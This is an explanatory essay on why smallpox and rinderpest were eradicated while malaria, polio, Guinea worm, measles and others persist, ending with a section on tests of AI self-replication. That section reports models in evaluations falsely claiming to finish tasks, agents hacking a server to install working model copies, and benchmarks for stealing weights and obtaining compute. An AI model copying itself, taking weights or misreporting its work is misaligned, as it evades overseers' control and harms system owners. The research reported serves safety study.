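The article *Smallpox* describes what a team did when it found a patient. It isolated the person at or near home, supplied food, and hired a guard to watch the house day and night until the patient's last scabs had fallen off. It vaccinated everyone the patient had met since falling ill and the residents of neighbouring houses and of villages within 5 kilometres, using maps and a census to check that nobody was missed. Then it alerted the authorities where the patient had probably caught the virus and anywhere the patient had since visited. At one point 150,000 field workers were going from village to village.

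The programme made small payments to beggar families in India so that they could isolate at home. Compulsion mostly backfired. Indian officials who tried to fine people for refusing vaccination ended up in long court cases with no apparent gain in compliance, and forcing patients into hospital led many families to hide them. Compulsion worked better in some crowded refugee camps, where people had to be vaccinated before they received food.

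The last patient to catch smallpox in India developed a rash on 24 May 1975, less than two years after the first statewide search.

### The last cases, and the search for hidden ones

By late 1975 Ethiopia was the only country where smallpox was still endemic. Teams used helicopters and local volunteers to reach scattered settlements during civil strife, and contained the last outbreak there in August 1976. But refugees had carried the virus into Somalia, whose government suppressed reports of cases that year. In October 1977 Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in the Somali town of Merca, became the last person to catch smallpox naturally, and none of his many contacts fell ill.

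*Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox* records two later cases, both associated with a laboratory, in Birmingham, England, in August and September 1978. One of the patients, Janet Parker, died. She had worked at the city's medical school, where a laboratory kept the virus.

Countries would give up vaccination only if they trusted that every other country was free of smallpox. WHO therefore sent independent commissions of scientists to formerly endemic areas at least two years after the last known case. In total, 22 commissions visited 63 countries. Indonesia told its visitors that they could go anywhere, see any record and question anyone, and most countries followed its example. In India, searchers covered 110 million households in more than half a million villages and 260 urban areas between March and November 1976, according to the University of Michigan Library's *Zero smallpox*.

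Two years was long enough because a surviving chain of infection would have had to pass through about 50 people in that time, giving searchers many chances to notice it. If each person had even a 10 per cent chance of being noticed, independently of the others, the whole chain would have had about a 0.5 per cent chance of escaping notice (0.9⁵⁰). With a 1 per cent chance per person, it would have had about a 60 per cent chance, so the result depended on active searching. Falling immunity after the mass campaigns also helped, since any remaining virus would have spread more and been easier to find.

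This reasoning fails if a government conceals cases, because the chances of detection are then no longer independent. Iran and Iraq both concealed cases in the early 1970s. Some governments, including China's, were not in contact with WHO when the programme began. WHO did not have adequate communication with every country until 1979, and the global commission could not certify eradication before then.

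### What made smallpox eradicable

Six conditions explain most of the success. Four were biological luck, although people had to discover them before they could use them. The other two, a good vaccine and political agreement, took deliberate work.

Smallpox had **no animal reservoir**. Nobody could be sure of this in 1967, and the campaign against yellow fever had already failed because monkeys carried that virus. Arita surveyed 26 institutions that handled large numbers of primates and learned of five unpublished outbreaks of monkeypox, a related virus, but no human cases. Doctors identified the first human monkeypox cases in 1970. Field studies followed, and Fenner and colleagues concluded that monkeypox could not sustain itself by spreading between people. That conclusion is now out of date, because the disease, now called mpox, has spread from person to person in many countries. Laboratories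 in the Netherlands and the Soviet Union caused another scare when they reported animal viruses that looked identical to smallpox, but these turned out to be laboratory contamination.

Researchers also had to rule out a reservoir in the environment. A Dutch team had found live virus in scabs after 13 years, so an old scab might have started a new outbreak, much as an infected USB stick can reintroduce Conficker. In the field, however, the virus remained able to infect people for only days or weeks, unless someone deliberately inoculated them with it.

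Smallpox had **no lasting carriers** either. Survivors were immune essentially for life, and people whose infections were too mild to notice did not pass them on, so smallpox teams could concentrate on people who were visibly ill. Tuberculosis bacteria, by contrast, can lie dormant in a person for decades.

The **visible rash** made people with smallpox easy to recognise, even for villagers with no medical training. From 1971, searchers showed people a picture of a patient and asked whether they had seen anyone similar. It was lucky that smallpox caused such a visible rash, but the low share of cases reported in India shows that the rash was of little use until searchers went round asking about it.

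**Slow spread between close contacts** gave the teams time to act. Ten to 14 days usually separated one generation of smallpox cases from the next, and people rarely caught the virus in markets or schools. Field studies in what are now Pakistan and Bangladesh between 1965 and 1968 showed that cases clustered in a few places, although many experts had believed that the virus spread quickly and easily. *Lessons and Benefits* calls this kind of containment neither feasible nor effective against measles, which spreads too fast.

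The **vaccine** was partly luck as well, because a related virus happened to protect people against smallpox. But Edward Jenner demonstrated vaccination more than 175 years before eradication, and for most of that time the vaccine often failed in hot climates. Manufacturers had to learn to freeze-dry it so that it survived heat, and laboratories had to test batches until their results agreed. *Smallpox Eradication*, a review of the campaign in Africa, describes the bifurcated needle, a modified sewing-machine needle that held a drop of vaccine between two prongs. Almost anyone could learn to use it in a few minutes, and it saved a lot of vaccine. A single successful vaccination gave strong protection for at least 10 to 20 years, so teams did not have to keep returning to the same people.

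**Political agreement** was the least secure of the six. WHO could persuade countries but not compel them, and it never had more than about 150 professional staff on the programme. The disease's severity helped because every government feared it, though officials had less reason to care where the milder form, variola minor, was common. Fenner and colleagues found that most governments and agencies lost interest after five or six years. They also admit that several national programmes nearly failed and that unpredictable political events often decided the outcome.

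### Rinderpest as a test of the conditions

Conditions for eradication based on one success may apply only to that success. Rinderpest, or cattle plague, offers a check because it was the second disease to be eradicated, and it affected animals. A major outbreak in Africa in the late nineteenth century killed an estimated 90 per cent of cattle and contributed to famine, according to *Transboundary Diseases and One Health Approach Implications for Global Health Threats*. The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations and the World Organisation for Animal Health declared rinderpest eradicated in 2011.

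Most of the conditions that helped eradicate smallpox also applied to rinderpest. *Eradicating the Scourge of Peste Des Petits Ruminants from the World* lists the shared conditions, including a short infectious period, no carriers, spread only by close contact, and a vaccine that gave lasting immunity after one dose. Rinderpest had no equally distinctive rash. Its signs included fever, diarrhoea and discharge from the nose, so simple diagnostic tests had to help identify cases, as a picture card did for smallpox.

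The largest difference is that rinderpest had several kinds of host. It infected buffaloes, giraffes, pigs and other animals besides cattle, according to *Transboundary Animal Diseases, an Overview of 17 Diseases*. But wild animals apparently did not keep the virus going on a scale that mattered, perhaps because their populations were too small or scattered to sustain it without reinfection from cattle. A replicator can therefore have several kinds of host and still meet the condition about reservoirs, provided that the hosts out of reach cannot sustain it by themselves.

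Both campaigns also moved from mass vaccination to targeting known infection. From the 1960s, rinderpest programmes tried to vaccinate every country's entire cattle population each year. This worked in most places but not in Ethiopia, Uganda and Sudan, where herders moved around and governments had little money. *A Novel Integrated and Labile eHealth System for Monitoring Dog Rabies Vaccination* reports that these countries succeeded within a few years once they concentrated on communities known to have the disease. As with smallpox, they needed local people to help find the infection.

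The rinderpest campaign was still much slower. The first large coordinated programme began in 15 African countries in 1961, fifty years before the virus was declared eradicated, according to *Strategies for the Global Eradication of Peste des Petits Ruminants*.

Two successes are weak evidence for a checklist of conditions for eradication. We cannot tell from them which conditions are essential, and meeting the conditions is clearly not enough, because measles has an effective vaccine and no animal reservoir but still circulates. A better test is under way with peste des petits ruminants, a disease of sheep and goats caused by a relative of the rinderpest virus. The people trying to eradicate it have written down in advance why they think it meets the conditions, so a failure would count against the list.

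### Why the last cases are worth the money

*Lessons and Benefits* estimates what smallpox cost the world in 1967.

| Yearly cost | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Vaccination in developing countries | 50 |
| Care of patients in developing countries | Over 20 |
| Lost productivity in developing countries, mainly from deaths | Over 1,000 |
| Prevention in industrialised countries | 350 |

These numbers are rough, because the costs of care and lost productivity are extrapolated from India and the last row assumes that industrialised countries other than the United States spent 25 cents per person. But smallpox clearly cost far more than eradicating it did. The programme cost about $298 million from 1967 to 1979, or $23 million a year. Smallpox was costing about $420 million a year even without the lost productivity, so the world recovered the money in less than nine months. The United States,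 the largest donor, was estimated to save the equivalent of all its contributions every 26 days.

The savings are so large because they continue for ever. If eradication saves S dollars a year and the discount rate is r, the savings are worth S/r today. With S at $420 million and r at 5 per cent, that is $8.4 billion, or about $5.2 billion if the savings begin only after ten years. Even at the lower value, and without counting the lives saved, spending $300 million made financial sense if the chance of success was more than about 6 per cent.

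Countries already free of the disease get almost none of these savings if control stops just short of eradication, because they have to keep vaccinating. The final cases also become very expensive to find. The 1976 household search in India took place after the country's last case, so its cost per case prevented would look absurd in an ordinary health budget, but the search was valuable because it allowed vaccination to stop.

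Eradication also requires every country to succeed. If each of the 31 endemic countries and territories had an independent 98 per cent chance of eliminating smallpox, the chance that all of them would succeed would have been 53 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it would have been 20 per cent. A rich country may therefore do better to pay for a poor country's campaign than to keep protecting itself at home.

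The economist Scott Barrett argued in 2004 that countries can have strong incentives to take part in eradication because the benefits can far exceed the costs, according to the systematic review *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* The smallpox campaign shows that governments may respond poorly to such incentives. More than 80 per cent of the $420 million in yearly spending was in industrialised countries, yet endemic countries paid about two thirds of the programme's costs, and WHO struggled to raise a few million dollars more. Fenner and colleagues blame three-to-five-year budgets and the fact that patients are grateful for treatment but don't notice the illnesses that prevention spares them.

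Smallpox is close to a best case, though. Suppose that controlling another disease costs $20 million a year, and that eradicating it would take 20 years and cost $300 million. At the same discount rate, the savings would be worth only about $150 million, so permanent control would be cheaper even if eradication were certain to work, though the illness and deaths avoided could still justify eradication. Harder targets can easily cost more than smallpox did. *The cost of disease eradication. Smallpox and bovine tuberculosis* (1999) reports that the United States spent $450 million over 50 years clearing tuberculosis from many of its cattle herds. Donors are unlikely to knowingly fund a campaign as long as the one against rinderpest.

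A failed attempt can also damage later ones. After the malaria campaign failed, several aid agencies decided not to fund any more eradication efforts, and smallpox workers faced this reluctance throughout their programme.

### The viruses that remain in laboratories

Some experts wanted WHO to require the destruction of all smallpox virus, but its programme did not go that far. The last known stocks are in two government laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. People who want the stocks destroyed argue that they are no longer needed for research and that the virus could escape, as the Birmingham cases suggest. Opponents reply that the stocks may still have scientific value, particularly if smallpox returns from an unknown source.

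Rinderpest virus was kept in more places. Fournié, Beauvais and colleagues surveyed 150 countries after the 2011 declaration and found that 44 laboratories in 35 countries held material containing the virus (*Rinderpest Virus Sequestration and Use in Posteradication Era*, 2013). Some of it was weakened vaccine strains, but laboratories also had strains collected from outbreaks, and vaccine production and experiments continued.

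Destroying every sample would reduce the risk of an accident, but the viruses could still return because their genetic sequences are known and someone could in principle rebuild them. Smallpox could also do more damage now than in 1977, because countries have stopped routine vaccination and most people born after that have no immunity.

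## Diseases that were held down but not eradicated

Smallpox and rinderpest met nearly every condition for eradication. Most other infections meet only some, and campaigns have greatly reduced several of these infections without eradicating them.

### Malaria and tools that wear out

In 1955 WHO launched a programme to eradicate malaria. Teams sprayed the inside walls of houses with DDT, an insecticide that keeps killing for months, because many malaria mosquitoes rest on a wall after biting someone. Once few people had the parasite, health workers would find and treat the remaining cases with drugs such as chloroquine, and the spraying could stop.

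Spraying works because a mosquito cannot pass on the malaria parasite until about ten days after picking it up. If 90 per cent of mosquitoes survive each day, about 35 per cent live that long. If spraying cuts daily survival to 70 per cent, fewer than 3 per cent do, and those that do have less time left to bite people. In the standard malaria model, the two effects together lower the reproduction number about fortyfold, for example from 20 to 0.5.

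Resistance can undo this quickly. If the mosquitoes become partly resistant and daily survival recovers to 80 per cent, the reproduction number in the same example rises back to 2.9. DDT-resistant mosquitoes had already appeared in Greece by the early 1950s, and one argument for a fast worldwide campaign was that it could finish before resistance spread. Chloroquine-resistant parasites appeared in South-East Asia and South America around the end of the decade.

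The programme also left out most of sub-Saharan Africa, where malaria was worst. *Revisiting the Basic Reproductive Number for Malaria and Its Implications for Malaria Control* (Smith, McKenzie and colleagues, 2007) estimated basic reproduction numbers from about 1 to more than 3,000 across 121 African populations. Even a fortyfold cut would leave the number well above 1 in many of those populations.

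Elsewhere the gains were large but often temporary. Sri Lanka had more than a million malaria cases a year in the 1940s and reported 17 in 1963. It then stopped spraying, and an epidemic in 1968 and 1969 caused more than half a million cases. The United States, which had paid for most of the worldwide programme, had cut its support by then. In 1969 the World Health Assembly accepted that many countries could not eradicate malaria in the foreseeable future and should go back to controlling it.

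Malaria caused about 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, according to UN News (2025). allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* reports that cases rose by nine million in a year and that 95 per cent of the deaths were in Africa. Still, WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026) reports that 47 countries have been certified malaria-free and that another 37 had fewer than 1,000 cases in 2024. Sri Lanka eliminated malaria on its second attempt and was certified in 2016.

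Malaria control again faces drug resistance and a shortage of money. Today's standard treatments rely on artemisinin drugs, and WHO's *World malaria report 2025* lists at least eight African countries with confirmed or suspected partial resistance to them. Kenya's confirmed cases fell by about a third between 2023 and 2026, to 3.64 million a year, but its health minister said the country had only 15 per cent of the money its malaria strategy needed that year (KBC's *Progress against malaria*). Sri Lanka's experience suggests that cutting spending now would be dangerous.

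### Polio: silent infections and a vaccine that can spread

The campaign to eradicate polio began in 1988, when the disease paralysed an estimated 350,000 people a year, and was meant to finish by 2000. It is still unfinished, but two of the three types of wild poliovirus are gone, and by the 2020s the remaining one was endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

Health workers cannot rely on symptoms to find polio as they did to find smallpox, because most people who catch polio have none and only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis. A chain of 200 infections has a 37 per cent chance of paralysing nobody (0.995²⁰⁰). By the time a doctor sees the first paralysed child, the virus may have reached several towns. Teams therefore also test sewage, which can show that the virus is in a city with no known cases, but not which households have it.

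Polio vaccinators cannot vaccinate only around known patients, so they have to reach nearly every child, repeatedly. In Afghanistan and Pakistan, teams keep missing children in the same districts because of attacks on vaccinators, bans on house-to-house visits and parents' distrust.

The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus. It is cheap and protects the gut, where the virus multiplies, and vaccinated children can pass the weakened virus to others and immunise them too. But where many children are unvaccinated, the weakened virus can circulate for months and regain the ability to paralyse. The injected vaccine contains killed virus, so it cannot do this, but children who have had only that vaccine can still carry and spread poliovirus. The campaign has therefore not been able to rely on the injected vaccine alone to stop outbreaks.

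| Year | Wild polio cases worldwide | Cases from circulating vaccine-derived virus |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | About 350,000 (estimate) | No reliable count |
| 2017 | 22 | 96 |
| 2020 | 140 | About 1,100 |
| 2021 | 6 | About 700 |
| 2024 | 99 | About 300 |

These figures come from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, which runs the campaign. The initiative counted about 40 wild cases in 2025.

Much of the rise in vaccine-derived polio cases came after April 2016, when countries stopped using the type 2 part of the oral vaccine. Wild type 2 virus was extinct, so that part of the vaccine seemed able only to do harm. But vaccine-derived type 2 virus was still circulating in a few places, and children born after the change had no gut immunity to it. The main tool for stopping the resulting outbreaks was the same live type 2 vaccine, which started further outbreaks where teams reached too few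 children. By 2024 these outbreaks had paralysed more than 3,000 children. Since 2021 teams have mostly used a redesigned vaccine that is much less likely to revert to a form that causes paralysis.

Countries could simply stop vaccinating against smallpox once the disease was gone, but stopping the oral polio vaccine is risky, and the polio campaign will have to do it again for the other types of the virus.

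### Guinea worm in dogs

Guinea worm looks far easier to eradicate than polio. People catch it by drinking water that contains tiny water fleas carrying the larvae. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long comes out through a blister, usually on the leg or foot. People often put the limb in water to ease the severe pain, and the worm then releases new larvae. No drug or vaccine exists, but a cloth filter removes the fleas, and keeping patients out of ponds stops new larvae from getting into the water.

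The campaign used these simple methods to reduce human cases from an estimated 3.5 million in 1986 to 15 in 2024, as Hopkins, Weiss and colleagues report in *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)*. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) gives a provisional count of 10 for 2025. One person was known to have the disease in the first four months of 2026, according to The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #331* (2026).

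In 2012, however, health workers began finding the same worm in dogs. Dogs can pick it up from water or by eating raw fish or fish guts, and they can't be taught to filter what they drink. In 2025 there were 694 cases and infections, 10 in humans and 684 in animals (The Carter Center, 2026). Animal infections had risen from 664 the year before, so the worm's total population hardly changed even though human cases fell by a third. Since 2023, WHO's criteria have required three years without an adult worm in people or animals anywhere, so the campaign is much further from its goal than the 10 human cases suggest.

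Dogs are a more manageable reservoir than the monkeys that carry yellow fever. Most dogs have owners, who can tie them up in the months when the worm spreads most and bury fish waste. Teams can also treat ponds with a chemical that kills the water fleas. Chad reported 496 animal infections in 2023 and 147 in 2025. Wild hosts are harder to control. Baboons seem to keep the worm circulating in Ethiopia, where the man who fell ill in January 2026 had drunk from ponds that baboons used. Investigators visited 3,286 households after his case and found no other infection. In South Sudan the worm has turned up in small wild cats and civets.

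Cameroon shows how quickly a country can lose its progress against Guinea worm. It had no cases after 1997 and was certified free of the disease in 2007, but in 2019 it found worms that had arrived from Chad, probably in dogs. Hopkins and colleagues write that it was slow to restart its programme. By 2025 it had 445 infected animals, 64 per cent of the world's total, and in April 2026 WHO declared the disease endemic there again. All the infections were in 19 villages in one district. A stronger effort has since cut the number from 250 in the first four months of 2025 to 88 in the same months of 2026.

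Even these counts are too low. The Carter Center reports genetic evidence from the worms that every endemic country is missing some infections. WHO's *Dracunculiasis eradication* (2026) says that eradication has taken longer than planned and that the target "still feels some distance away".

### Measles returns when vaccination slips

Measles has no silent carriers and no animal reservoir, and two doses of vaccine protect about 97 per cent of people for life. But it spreads so easily that a small fall in vaccination can bring it back.

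The share of American kindergarten children with the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine fell from 95.2 per cent in 2019–2020 to 92.4 per cent in 2025–2026, according to The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026). If those shares applied to everyone, the vaccine protected 97 per cent of recipients, and measles had a basic reproduction number of 12, the low end of the usual range, the effective number would have risen from 0.92 to 1.24. With a basic number of 15, both results would be above 1, so the calculation mainly shows how little margin there is for keeping the effective number below 1. Some places also have much lower coverage than the national average. In a community with 60 per cent coverage, the effective number would be about 5, even with a basic number of 12.

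On 17 November 2026 the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's arm in the Americas, withdrew measles elimination status from the United States, Mexico and Bolivia. A country loses the status when the same strain circulates continuously for at least 12 months. The Americas became the first WHO region to eliminate measles in 2016, regained the status in 2024 after outbreaks in Venezuela and Brazil, and lost it again in November 2025 because of Canada (Xinhua, *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status*, 2026).

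The United States had held its measles elimination status since 2000. It had 5,412 confirmed cases in 2026 by 12 November, and The Korea Times' *US loses measles elimination status after nearly three decades* (2026) reports 13 deaths since the start of 2025. The virus has spread largely among unvaccinated people (PBS News, *U.S. and Mexico officially lose measles-elimination status*, 2026). Outbreaks were larger in Guatemala, with 28,543 cases and 28 deaths in the first 28 weeks of 2026, and in Mexico, with 12,120 cases and 17 deaths in the same period (PAHO, 2026).

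Under PAHO's rules, measles becomes "endemic" after 12 months of transmission, even if it has not necessarily reached a lasting equilibrium. A long outbreak among clusters of unvaccinated people can meet this rule and then run out of people to infect. Canada declared its outbreak over in October 2026, less than a year after losing its measles elimination status, and will regain that status if it can show 12 months without transmission.

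Worldwide, vaccination has never come close to the level needed to end measles. In 2025, 84 per cent of children had a first dose and 77 per cent a second, according to Africanews' *Measles deaths hit historic low, WHO warns of vaccine gaps* (2026). Nearly 10 million people caught the disease that year and about 72,000 died. Control efforts have cut annual deaths by 91 per cent since 2000, but 59 countries still had large or disruptive outbreaks in 2025, including 11 that had once been declared free of measles.

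### Infections that wait inside people

Measles needs a city of several hundred thousand people to persist without a break, but chickenpox can persist in a village because the virus stays in nerve cells for life after the rash clears. It can return decades later as shingles, and a child who touches the blisters can catch chickenpox.

About a third of people get shingles at some point in their lives, when chickenpox virus that has stayed in their body reactivates. In a village of 1,000 people who live to about 80, that makes roughly four cases a year, and each can give chickenpox to people who haven't had it. Chickenpox can therefore vanish from the village for twenty years and return without a visitor bringing it, once enough children have been born. Black (1975), in *Infectious Diseases in Primitive Societies*, found this pattern in isolated Amazonian communities, where viruses that stay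 in the body, such as chickenpox and herpes, were well established, while measles arrived only from outside and died out.

Tuberculosis has a similar but much larger reservoir. WHO estimates that about a quarter of the world's population has been infected with the bacterium, and 5 to 10 per cent of infected people eventually fall ill, sometimes decades later. If all transmission stopped today and one in 2,000 of these two billion people fell ill over the next year, there would still be a million new patients, each of whom could start new chains of infection.

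The estimate that two billion people carry tuberculosis may be too high, because the usual tests detect an immune response rather than living bacteria. In *Is Mycobacterium tuberculosis infection life long?*, Behr, Edelstein and Ramakrishnan (2019) argue that most people who test positive have probably cleared the infection, and that most of those who fall ill do so within two years of catching it. If they are right, the reservoir is much smaller, and stopping transmission would reduce the disease faster than the estimate implies. But no test reliably identifies the people who still carry live bacteria, so health services trying to clear the reservoir would have to treat many people who don't need it.

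### Why SARS ended and COVID-19 did not

SARS and COVID-19 are caused by closely related coronaviruses, and both began in China with no vaccine available. SARS appeared in November 2002 and spread to more than two dozen countries, infecting about 8,100 people and killing 774. WHO announced on 5 July 2003 that the chains of transmission had been broken. Apart from a few cases linked to laboratories or animals in the following year, SARS has not come back, while COVID-19 is still spreading worldwide.

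Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) explained much of this difference sixteen years before COVID-19 existed. Their paper, *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, adds a second number to the reproduction number: θ, the share of transmission that takes place before symptoms appear or without any. If health workers isolate every patient as soon as symptoms begin, and isolation works perfectly, the only infections left are those that θ describes. The reproduction number becomes

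**R₀ × θ**

and the outbreak shrinks if θ is below 1/R₀.

Fraser and colleagues estimated that θ, the share of transmission that occurs before or without symptoms, was under 11 per cent for SARS, whose patients were most infectious a week or more after falling ill. With an R₀ of 3, perfect isolation of people with symptoms would cut the reproduction number to about 0.33. Even if isolation failed to prevent a quarter of the transmission after symptoms began, the number would be only about 1. They estimated θ at 30 to 50 per cent for influenza and 80 per cent or more for HIV, so isolating people with symptoms would do little against HIV.

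COVID-19 turned out to resemble influenza more than SARS. Johansson, Quandelacy and colleagues (2021) estimated in *SARS-CoV-2 Transmission From People Without COVID-19 Symptoms* that 59 per cent of transmission came from people without symptoms, including those who developed them later. With an R₀ of 3, even perfect isolation of people with symptoms would leave a reproduction number of about 1.8. The estimate comes from a model that assumes how infectious people are at each stage, but that share would have to be below 33 per cent for isolation alone to work at that R₀.

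COVID-19 could be eliminated locally even though it spread readily before symptoms appeared. New Zealand did this in 2020 with closed borders and a strict lockdown, which reduced contact even among people who felt well. China kept infections very low for longer. But these measures were expensive, had to continue as long as the virus spread elsewhere, and became less effective as more infectious variants appeared. By the time good vaccines were available, the virus was on every continent and had spread among wild deer in North America. Immunity to infection also faded within months.

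SARS was not eradicated in the strict sense either. Bats still carry closely related viruses, so another one could infect people.

### Does an endemic infection become mild?

During the pandemic, many people hoped that COVID-19 would become harmless once it was endemic. *Immunological characteristics govern the transition of COVID-19 to endemicity* (Lavine, Bjørnstad and Antia, 2021) makes the best case for this, based on four other coronaviruses that circulate constantly and mostly cause colds. People catch these again and again because immunity to infection fades quickly, but immunity to severe illness lasts much longer. Nearly everyone is first infected in early childhood, when the illness is usually mild.

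If COVID-19 follows the same course, older people will already have some protection when they are infected, and only small children will be infected for the first time. In the model, the share of infections that are fatal could eventually fall below that of seasonal influenza, about 0.1 per cent, even if the virus itself doesn't change. The length of the transition depends on how fast the virus spreads. Without vaccines, many people die during the transition, because older people also have to go through a first infection.

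The argument depends on first infections being mild in children. Lavine and colleagues point out that a coronavirus that was dangerous to children would stay dangerous after becoming endemic. Malaria follows this pattern. People who survive repeated infections become fairly well protected against severe malaria, but the first few infections come in early childhood and are the most dangerous, so about three quarters of malaria deaths in Africa are among children under five.

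Some people argue instead that a virus evolves to be milder because a dead host cannot spread it. The best-documented case only partly supports this. In 1950 Australia released myxoma virus to control rabbits, and it killed more than 99 per cent of those it infected. Frank Fenner, who later chaired the smallpox commission, found that the virus became less deadly within a few years, but most strains still killed 70 to 95 per cent of laboratory rabbits. These strains kept rabbits alive and infectious for longer than the original virus did, while the mildest strains spread less well. The pressure to become milder is even weaker for COVID-19, since most transmission happens before the infected person is seriously ill.

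An endemic disease can still be deadly. Malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, and tuberculosis killed about 1.23 million, according to WHO's *Global tuberculosis report 2025*. Both have been endemic for thousands of years. Smallpox was endemic for centuries, and its main form still killed about 30 per cent of the people who caught it.

### Biology, money or attention

One way to separate these causes is to look for places where the same infection had different outcomes.

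| Infection | Where it declined or disappeared | Where it persisted or returned | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | Sri Lanka, certified in 2016 | Sri Lanka after 1963 | Whether surveillance and control continued |
| Polio | India, last wild case in 2011 | Afghanistan and Pakistan | Whether vaccinators could reach every child |
| Guinea worm | Chad, 496 animal infections in 2023 and 147 in 2025 | Cameroon, 224 in 2023 and 445 in 2025 | How quickly the programme responded |
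| Measles | United States, 2000 to 2024 | United States from 2025 | Vaccination coverage |

The Guinea worm comparison is the cleanest, because genetic tests show that the worms on both sides of the border between Chad and Cameroon belong to a single population, so the worms' biology can't explain why infections fell on one side and rose on the other. The malaria comparison is weaker, since mosquitoes, drugs and housing all changed between Sri Lanka's two attempts. Sri Lanka's success is also weak evidence of what would work in the parts of Africa where malaria spreads far more intensely.

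In *Malaria resurgence*, Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012) looked at the question more systematically. They found 75 times since the 1930s that malaria came back after a period of control, and collected the explanations given at the time or later. A weakened control programme was at least part of the explanation in 68 cases, most often because of a lack of money. Resistance to drugs or insecticides played a part in only 24. These are other people's judgements about causes, and a lapsed programme is easier to notice than a gradual rise in resistance, but the gap is still large.

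Biology matters more for the other infections. The world could not have ended COVID-19 by isolating patients with symptoms on any plausible budget, and health workers will not find everyone who carries live tuberculosis bacteria through better funding alone. Polio falls in between. Silent infections and the live vaccine make eradication much harder, but India faced both and succeeded.

Biology also determines how long a campaign must last, and a longer campaign gives governments more chances to lose interest. Eradicating smallpox took about a decade of intensive work. The polio campaign is in its fourth decade and has recently cost about $1 billion a year. Few diseases have an advocate like former US president Jimmy Carter, who kept attention on Guinea worm and whose fundraising enabled the Carter Center to spend $500 million, according to CBS News' *A year after Jimmy Carter's death, the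 disease he swore to eradicate*.

As with smallpox, the last infections take the most work to find. In 2025, Guinea worm programmes investigated more than a million reports of possible infections and confirmed 694, or about one in 1,400.

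## Tests and incidents of AI systems copying themselves

AI systems have no record comparable to the forty years of case counts from the Guinea worm campaign or the almost six years of Conficker logs. Researchers have run tests lasting from a few hours to a week, and in 2026 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by operating a computer) broke into several real organisations. These tests and break-ins show which steps of replication AI systems can manage, but very little about how long a population of copies would last.

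A language model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. A large model's weights can fill 100 gigabytes or more. A working copy also needs software to run the model, a harness (the program that lets the model issue commands and receive the results), and a machine with enough memory, usually in a graphics processor (GPU). A conventional worm is a far smaller file that an ordinary computer can run.

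### Obtaining weights, money and machines

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, use the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the ability to acquire resources, make copies and cope with unfamiliar problems. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a set of tests for much of this ability. AISI's *RepliBench* has 20 families of tasks, divided among four abilities. (The announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.)

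| Ability | Example task | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Struggled against the more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a cloud provider | Handled providers' websites and cryptocurrency well, but failed the identity check completely |
| Replicating onto compute | Set up copies on a network of machines that can then do the same | Struggled |
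| Persistence | Build a system for commanding a network of machines, to a fixed specification | Struggled to set up robust, lasting copies from scratch |

The best of the seven models scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. The scoring is generous, because a model passes a task if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model with a 7 per cent chance of success on each attempt would pass 52 per cent of the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰). Allowing ten attempts may be fair for opening a cloud account, where it is easy to try again, but it is less realistic for stealing weights, since one failure could alert the people guarding them.

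The example task for persistence ends once the system meets its specification. It tests a skill that a rogue population might need, but doesn't measure how long the population would survive attempts to dismantle it.

A model that fails an essential task in AISI's tests probably can't replicate in the real world, but AISI doesn't claim that a model which passed every task could. Some models' scores may understate what they could do, because some reported finishing tasks without having done anything and others refused to continue after recognising a simulation.

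Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that models' success rate on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the improvement appeared only in controlled, simplified environments. The institute considered models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computing resources. A population of self-copying models can't last without that access, so the higher success rate is weaker evidence about persistence than it first appears.

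### Starting a working copy

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China made an early claim that AI systems had crossed a "red line" by replicating themselves. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that they gave two models ten trials each. A model from Meta produced a working copy in 50 per cent of its trials, and one from Alibaba in 90 per cent. With so few trials, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 24 to 76 per cent for Meta's model and 60 to 98 per cent for Alibaba's, so the results can't establish which model was better at replicating itself.

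BGR objects that the models were following orders and that the researchers had supplied the tools. The first objection matters if the concern is that a model might copy itself unprompted, but not if it is that a person might tell it to. The second is weaker, since any AI agent needs tools to operate a computer. A more serious limitation is that the Fudan team gave the agent access to the place where it would put the copy. In a follow-up paper in 2025, a smaller Alibaba model copied itself in 70 per cent of trials, again with direct access to the destination.

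Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, removed part of that help in 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, install a model and its harness there, and get the new copy to respond. The table gives the share of runs that reached each stage, excluding runs in which the model refused.

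| Model | Runs | Full control of the server | Weights on the server | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% |

Even the oldest of Anthropic's Claude models took control of this easy target in every run, but it produced only two working copies. Nearly all the later improvement came in moving the weights and getting the model to run. The Claude models could not reach their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model, whose weights Alibaba publishes for anyone to download. The 81 per cent therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 could set up another model, whereas the Qwen models copied their own weights.

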